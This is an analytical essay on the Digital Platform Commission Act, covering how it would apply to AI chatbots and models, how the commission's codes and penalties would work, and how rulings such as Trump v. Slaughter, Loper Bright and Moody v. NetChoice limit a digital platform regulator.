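Bennet and Welch widened their bill in 2023 to cover AI. Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) reports that they expanded the definition of "digital platform" to include services that offer algorithmically generated content. They also clarified that an "algorithmic process" can generate content or make decisions, according to Akin's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023).

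The bill defines a digital platform as "an online service that serves as an intermediary facilitating interactions" between users, and between users and either outside sellers or the service itself, "including content primarily generated by algorithmic processes." An algorithmic process is a computation, including one that uses AI, that processes data to make a decision, generate content, or determine what information a platform's users see and in what order.

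The bill joins the two kinds of interaction with "and", which leaves it unclear whether a service needs both to count as a platform. If it does, a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time is not a platform. The broader reading, under which either kind is enough, seems better because the bill exempts businesses that sell online as a trivial part of their trade. A grocery chain with a small web shop would hardly need that exemption if every platform had to connect users with each other.

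The bill's specific provisions on algorithm audits apply only to "systemically important" platforms, so the definition matters less than it might seem. To qualify, a platform must have "significant engagement among users" as well as major national effects.

| System | Digital platform? | Subject to the audit provisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Social media feed | Yes, as part of one | Yes, if the platform is systemically important |
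| Companion chatbot | Probably | Probably not |
| Model sold to businesses through an interface | Unclear | Probably not |
| Model used only inside its developer | Almost certainly not | No |

The bill clearly covers social media feeds, since it explicitly mentions the display of social media posts. Even for feeds, the commission would only have to decide, within 180 days of having three confirmed members, whether to write audit rules.

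A companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or romantic partner, generates content and deals directly with its user. It should count as a platform on the broader reading unless its owner qualifies for the small-business exemption. The commission could then include it in the bill's code of design rules to protect children. But the chatbot could have 100 million users and still fail the test for systemic importance, because its users don't engage with each other. It might pass if the company let them share characters or post their conversations. The commission could also try to require audits under its general power to write rules, but the company would reply that Congress meant audits only for the largest platforms.

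The commission's authority is unclear when a developer sells a model to retailers, who connect it to their own software. The bill counts a "back-end online-support system" as an online service, which supports the commission's authority, but it doesn't define "user." If the retailer is a user, the developer may be running a platform. If only the shopper is a user, the developer is just a supplier, because the retailer stands between the shopper and the model. The bill's main power to demand information covers platforms and companies under common ownership with them, but not outside suppliers. The commission could therefore audit how a social network uses an outside company's model but be unable to demand information from that company.

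The developer's internal model is the clearest gap in the commission's authority. No member of the public uses it, so it isn't an intermediary for anyone. If the developer also ran a covered chatbot, the commission could inquire into how the developer managed that business and might learn something about the internal model, but it would have no clear authority to set rules for that model.

### Existential risk and present harms

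Lewis's priorities in 2023 help explain why he showed little interest in models not yet in use. When the Social Impact Review interviewer asked whether he accepted that AI could wipe out humanity, he said that some of the people who warned of this were disingenuous and wanted to raise their companies' valuations and make Congress wary of basic regulation. He worried that "purely speculative harms" would distract from the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, invasions of privacy and disinformation.

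He may well have been right about some companies' motives, but a risk can be real even if a company exaggerates it for profit.

Computer hacking is hard to classify under Lewis's division between speculative and present harms. The AI developer Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan cited the announcement of Mythos's abilities as a reason for backing the House draft. A regulator that waited for a harmful application might act too late, since the model has the dangerous ability before anyone misuses it.

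One of the regulator's jobs would be to audit AI developers. Outside researchers generally have no legal power to demand evidence from a developer, so these audits would be useful even to people who think Lewis was wrong about existential risk, provided that Congress gave the regulator authority over models that aren't part of a platform.

### The White House Accord

Lewis also doubted that voluntary standards would be enough. In the same interview, he discussed the commitments seven AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He said that companies trade such promises off against growth and profit every day, and that some of these firms had already failed to protect privacy or prevent harassment under their own rules.

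The White House tried again in September 2026, when companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

The government can't legally penalize a company for leaving a voluntary accord. A company could drop a commitment when it became expensive, so Lewis's objection applies to this accord too.

### State laws and the limits of "accuracy"

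Public Knowledge has put less emphasis on the regulator in some of its recent work on AI. When the Trump administration asked for ideas in early 2025, the group's response, *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan* (Garcia, 2025), did not include a digital regulator among its four priorities, which were the right to train on copyrighted works, open-source research, public computing and data, and standards for transparency.

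A Public Knowledge paper cites rapid AI development as a reason to create a digital platform regulator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator*. In 2026, the group was still asking visitors to its website to tell Congress that it was time for one.

Most of Public Knowledge's recent fights have been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In November 2025, a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge replied that the group could agree with the president on one federal standard, but that only Congress could enact it. Trump signed an order on December 11, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

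In *Preemption Isn't Governance. We Need a Federal Framework for AI*, Purser (2026) would accept preemption only if Congress adds strong federal protections on the same issues. The House draft partly meets that condition. It would impose federal duties concerning catastrophic risk and, for three years, block state laws aimed at the development of AI models. It could therefore block a state law on the personal data that developers may train on without providing a federal replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by late November 2026 the technology industry had lost a preemption fight in the Senate and Congress was considering a federal minimum instead.

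The December order also told the FTC's chairman to issue a policy on AI, and the proposal that followed in July 2026 would treat some "suppression of accuracy" by AI developers as deception. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF* (2026) asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The three groups argue that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses disease, a less clear one for a system that rates job applicants, and none for a language model's behavior as a whole. Developers must choose how a chatbot behaves, and the groups consider those choices protected speech. They say the FTC may police a company's data practices, billing and marketing claims, but not the substance of its AI's output.

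This argument would limit Lewis's regulator too. The Bennet–Welch bill would allow rules against "harmful, abusive, anticompetitive, or deceptive bias" in the largest platforms' algorithms, which it defines to include those that generate content. A commission could use this wording to test whether a lending marketplace treats similar borrowers alike, or to punish a company for its chatbot's political output, much as the FTC proposed to do with the word "accuracy."

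## The Digital Platform Commission Act and the law on independent agencies

Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced the first version of the Digital Platform Commission Act on May 12, 2022. Peter Welch of Vermont, then in the House, followed a week later with a bill that Public Knowledge called nearly identical. Welch moved to the Senate in 2023, and on May 18 of that year the two introduced a joint version, S. 1671.

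The 2023 version addresses AI more directly. In its findings, Congress would declare that generative AI threatens to magnify the harms platforms already cause. Akin notes that the sponsors also added provisions on algorithm audits and public risk assessments. Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) reports others on a children's design code and age verification standards. The bill never advanced, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025. *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists the proposals for a digital regulator up to March 31, 2026. The list includes a 2026 version of an online privacy bill, but no new version of Bennet and Welch's bill.

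Public Knowledge endorsed both 2022 bills and said that Bennet's drew on ideas from Feld's book and on advocacy by Lewis and three colleagues. The link to Feld's book is plausible because the bill treats a platform's ability to seriously harm people by excluding them as one sign that it needs extra oversight. This is Feld's cost of exclusion without the formula. But Feld wasn't the only source. The bill also refers to a "duty of care" (to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) and a "duty to deal" (to serve others on fair terms), and it has companies help write codes of conduct. All three ideas appear in a 2020 proposal by Tom Wheeler, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman for Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Kimmelman used to run Public Knowledge and is one of the three colleagues it credits.

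Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a separate bill in July 2023, the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*. It would also create a commission for platforms, but would explicitly make national security part of its job. The four senators didn't treat the bills as competitors, and in January 2024 they wrote jointly to Chuck Schumer to ask for a new agency, warning that "it would be a mistake to fixate on AI" while ignoring the wider industry (Bennet, Welch and colleagues, 2024).

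### How a code becomes a rule

Under the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*, the president would appoint five commissioners to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and pick one as chair. No more than three could belong to the same party.

An 18-member Code Council would propose codes of conduct and technical standards. Six members would represent platforms, including at least three for the largest ones. Another six would come from public interest groups, universities and similar bodies, and six would be technical experts. Suppose a parents' group wants to stop video apps from automatically playing one clip after another for children:

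1. The group petitions the commission, which decides whether to start the process.
2. The Council collects comments, publishes the record and votes on whether to recommend a code. It must vote between 180 and 360 days after the process starts.
3. The commission takes public comments for another 45 to 90 days.
4. The commission adopts, changes or rejects the code, explains its decision, and issues a rule to carry it out.

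The two timed stages would take between seven and 15 months. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2024) describes the 90 days as a deadline for the commission's decision, but in the bill they limit only the comment period, and the final decision has no deadline.

The commission could also write rules without the Council, so the platforms' representatives couldn't block a rule by stalling. It would probably have to write the children's design code this way, because the code is due 180 days after the Senate confirms a third commissioner, and the Council can't vote on any proposal until at least 180 days into its own process.

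### Extra duties, penalties and money

The commission could write stricter rules for "systemically important" platforms. The rules could require these platforms to let users move their data, connect with competing services, explain their moderation policies, and publish regular assessments of how harmful content spreads. They could also require platforms to open data to outside researchers and make their services usable by people with disabilities. As with the audit rules, the commission would not have to write any of them.

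The merger provision is more aggressive. If one of these platforms wanted to buy a company, the commission could advise the FTC and the Justice Department on whether the deal conflicted with the commission's purposes. The two agencies would have to give that advice "substantial weight," and could reject a merger even if it didn't violate antitrust law. The commission's purposes include "a robust and competitive marketplace of ideas," so in principle the government could oppose a merger because of its effect on public debate.

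Penalties for knowing violations could reach 15 percent of a platform's annual global revenue. The commission could also order restitution, and private parties and state attorneys general could sue on their own, much as Feld had recommended. But the commission might need to go to court to collect fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties, and platforms would surely claim the same right.

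The 2022 bill would have authorized $100 million for the commission's first year, rising to $500 million a year by the fifth (Hendrix, 2022, *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*). The 2023 version kept both figures. An authorization is only permission to spend, so Congress would still have to approve the money and could deprive the agency of funds by refusing.

### The 2025 design

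Public Knowledge returned to the question of structure in July 2024, when it held a workshop with 25 experts. The result was a 2025 paper by Feld and Macpherson, in *Building the Digital Platform Commission*. Lisa Macpherson is Public Knowledge's policy director. According to Broadband Breakfast, the participants discussed three structures:

- **An independent commission like the FCC.** Such commissions tend to follow their procedures closely, especially when members of the minority party are watching.
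- **An executive agency.** It might put policy into practice faster, but could have trouble balancing its authority with that of other agencies.
- **A research body** modeled on NIST or the Commission on Civil Rights. It would set standards and publish findings, but couldn't punish anyone.

Feld and Macpherson chose the commission. The research body was the easiest option to reject, because the participants broadly agreed that the regulator needed power to write and enforce rules as well as to do research. The choice between the other two was closer. President Trump had fired both Democratic FTC commissioners a month before the paper came out, and they acknowledged in it that the firings cast doubt on the whole model.

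Participants also disagreed about whether the new agency should take over privacy or leave it to the FTC. Public Knowledge had proposed a split in 2024, with the regulator protecting privacy on platforms and a general privacy law covering everyone else. The new agency would oversee a dating app, for example, while the general law would cover a supermarket's loyalty program. This split stops being workable if the supermarket buys data from the app. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, who spoke at the paper's launch, found parts of the proposal compelling but thought it left gaps on privacy, content moderation and algorithmic fairness. According to New America's *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* (2025), he said Congress would need to clarify and strengthen the FTC's powers over privacy and cybersecurity even with a new commission.

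### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Rebecca Slaughter was one of the two commissioners Trump fired. The law allowed a president to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Trump cited none of these. He wrote to her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld that restriction.

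Public Knowledge took her side in *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondents* (Bergmayer and Phillips, 2025). It argued that the Constitution gives the president no inherent power to remove officials, and that Congress may set the terms on which they serve. It also argued that the FTC needs independence because its mandate covers so many industries.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that the FTC enforces and administers some 80 statutes, and called this the essence of executing the law, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A platform commission would have a narrower mandate, but that probably wouldn't save its independence, because it would issue binding rules, seek penalties and sue companies.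 Those are the same kinds of power that led the Court to put the FTC under presidential control.

Bennet and Welch's bill never had a clause protecting commissioners from removal. Its supporters still called the commission independent, and in 2022 Feld said it would resist attempts by a president of either party to manipulate platforms for political advantage. Before *Slaughter*, a court might have read some protection into the commissioners' fixed terms, but now even an explicit clause would almost certainly fail.

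The commission would keep its legal powers, such as requiring interoperability or auditing a news feed, and courts could still strike down rules it failed to justify. But a president could steer its investigations by firing commissioners who refused to cooperate.

Leibowitz and MacCarthy anticipated this at the Brookings panel in 2023. MacCarthy said that losing independent agencies would be a "huge disaster" and would force him to rethink parts of his design. Leibowitz was less worried because he thought a commission would still have members of both parties, so someone could at least dissent. This now looks too hopeful, because Trump left the Democrats' FTC seats empty. The same could happen under the bill. Three commissioners make a quorum and three may belong to the president's party, so a president could fire the other two and the commission could still act.

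At the panel, Lewis said only that he agreed independence would be better, not whether he would still want the agency without it. He said he feared the lack of a cop on the beat more than regulatory capture, but that doesn't address the risk of White House control. A regulator that goes easy on Facebook leaves people roughly where they are now, whereas one that takes orders from the White House could punish a platform for hosting the president's critics.

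Congress could limit the damage in a few ways, though none would restore what the Court took away. It could require at least one member of another party for a quorum. This would make one-party control harder, but a president who disliked the agency could then shut it down by firing the members from other parties. Allowing states and private parties to sue, as the bill does, is more useful because the president can't fire them.

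Another option is to put the research in a separate body. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Court left open whether Congress can still protect officials in legislative branch agencies. A research office that reported to Congress might therefore keep some independence. It would closely resemble the toothless body that Feld and Macpherson passed over, but it could publish evidence that a politically controlled commission wanted to ignore.

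Feld joined other experts to discuss such questions at a meeting on February 25, 2026, organized by institutes at George Washington and Vanderbilt universities. The Court had not yet ruled, but the organizers already expected an unfavorable decision. In *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, which followed the meeting, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) ask whether a commission is still better than a single director, how an agency can keep working through changes of administration, and whether industry fees could replace annual appropriations. *Slaughter* makes the first question harder for Public Knowledge, because a commission loses much of its advantage over a single director if a president can remove every member from outside his own party.

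### *Loper Bright* and the wording of the bill

For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a law means.

This matters because the bill does not define "user". If the commission read the word broadly enough to cover developers that only supply models to retailers, a court might once have accepted that reading as reasonable, but now it would accept it only if it thought the reading was the best one.

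Congress could respond by writing exact limits into the law. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Commentators Point to Loper Bright in Coming Fight Over FCC, FTC* (2026) mentions a good example, the federal law that bars a company from owning television stations that together reach more than 39 percent of the national audience. That number leaves little room for reinterpretation. But Lewis wants an agency because Congress is bad at keeping technical details current, and a limit that makes sense for platforms today may be unreasonable in five years.

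A better response is for Congress to state clearly which decisions it is leaving to the commission. *Loper Bright* allows this, as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress sets and explains its choices. The bill already does this once, where it requires the commission to define "significant nationwide economic, social, or political impacts" through a public rulemaking. Congress could do the same for "user" or define the word in the bill.

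Drafting matters even more for the biggest decisions, because under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to climate rules in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Feld wanted the regulator to have explicit power to break up companies, but the bill doesn't mention breakups. If the commission tried to split up Google under its general rulemaking power, it would very likely lose in court.

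Some justices might go further and hold that Congress can't delegate such broad choices. The bill tells the commission to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity," a famously vague phrase from broadcasting law. Justice Neil Gorsuch urged the Court in his *Slaughter* concurrence to develop its limits on delegation. A majority hasn't adopted that view, and in 2025 the Court upheld the FCC's broad authority over a phone and internet subsidy fund. The bill would still be safer with specific goals than with the broadcasting phrase.

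### The fear of a speech regulator

Conservative critics saw the bill as an attempt to control speech. TheBlaze's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* linked it to the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022 and soon abandoned. The bill's text gives this criticism some support. Its findings list disinformation and hate speech among the harms of platforms, and the commission could make the largest platforms report on "harmful content," a term the bill doesn't define. The bill doesn't explicitly let the commission order a platform to delete a lawful post, but a company that owes the commission annual reports and faces huge fines may delete such posts without an order.

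In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the full range of services the laws might cover. A majority also wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it chooses and arranges the posts in a feed, and that the government may not interfere just to produce a better balance of views. A commission rule that made Facebook show more local news or more opposing opinions would therefore be very hard to defend in court. The majority didn't decide whether the same protection applies to a feed that responds only to what users click on.

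MacCarthy had been more optimistic in 2023, when he thought the Court might let governments require platforms to carry political candidates and news organizations, as it had once let Congress require cable companies to carry local stations. Lewis was more cautious, and his position looks wiser after *Moody*. He told the Brookings panel that he wanted to try competition, transparency and better moderation practices before anyone challenged the foundations of the First Amendment. Public Knowledge had also proposed in 2018, according to its list of materials on the regulator, that dominant platforms give their users due process. A marketplace that suspended a seller, for instance, might have to give a reason and hear an appeal, but it could still decide which goods and posts to allow.

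Even disclosure rules carry some legal risk. In September 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought these requirements probably forced companies to speak on controversial subjects. The bill's reports on harmful content look similar. A rule that made platforms publish how many posts they remove and how many users win their appeals would be easier to defend, because companies would report facts without having to take a position on what counts as hateful.

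*Slaughter* gives the critics a stronger argument than they had in 2023. Public Knowledge's own brief cites the FTC's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. A judge blocked that investigation in August 2025 as probable retaliation for the group's speech. A president who controlled a platform commission could demand internal records from social networks in the same way. Congress could reduce the danger by forbidding the commission to consider political viewpoint in its rules, investigations or merger advice. The Communications Act has long denied the FCC any power to censor broadcasts. Bennet and Welch borrowed much from that law but left this protection out.
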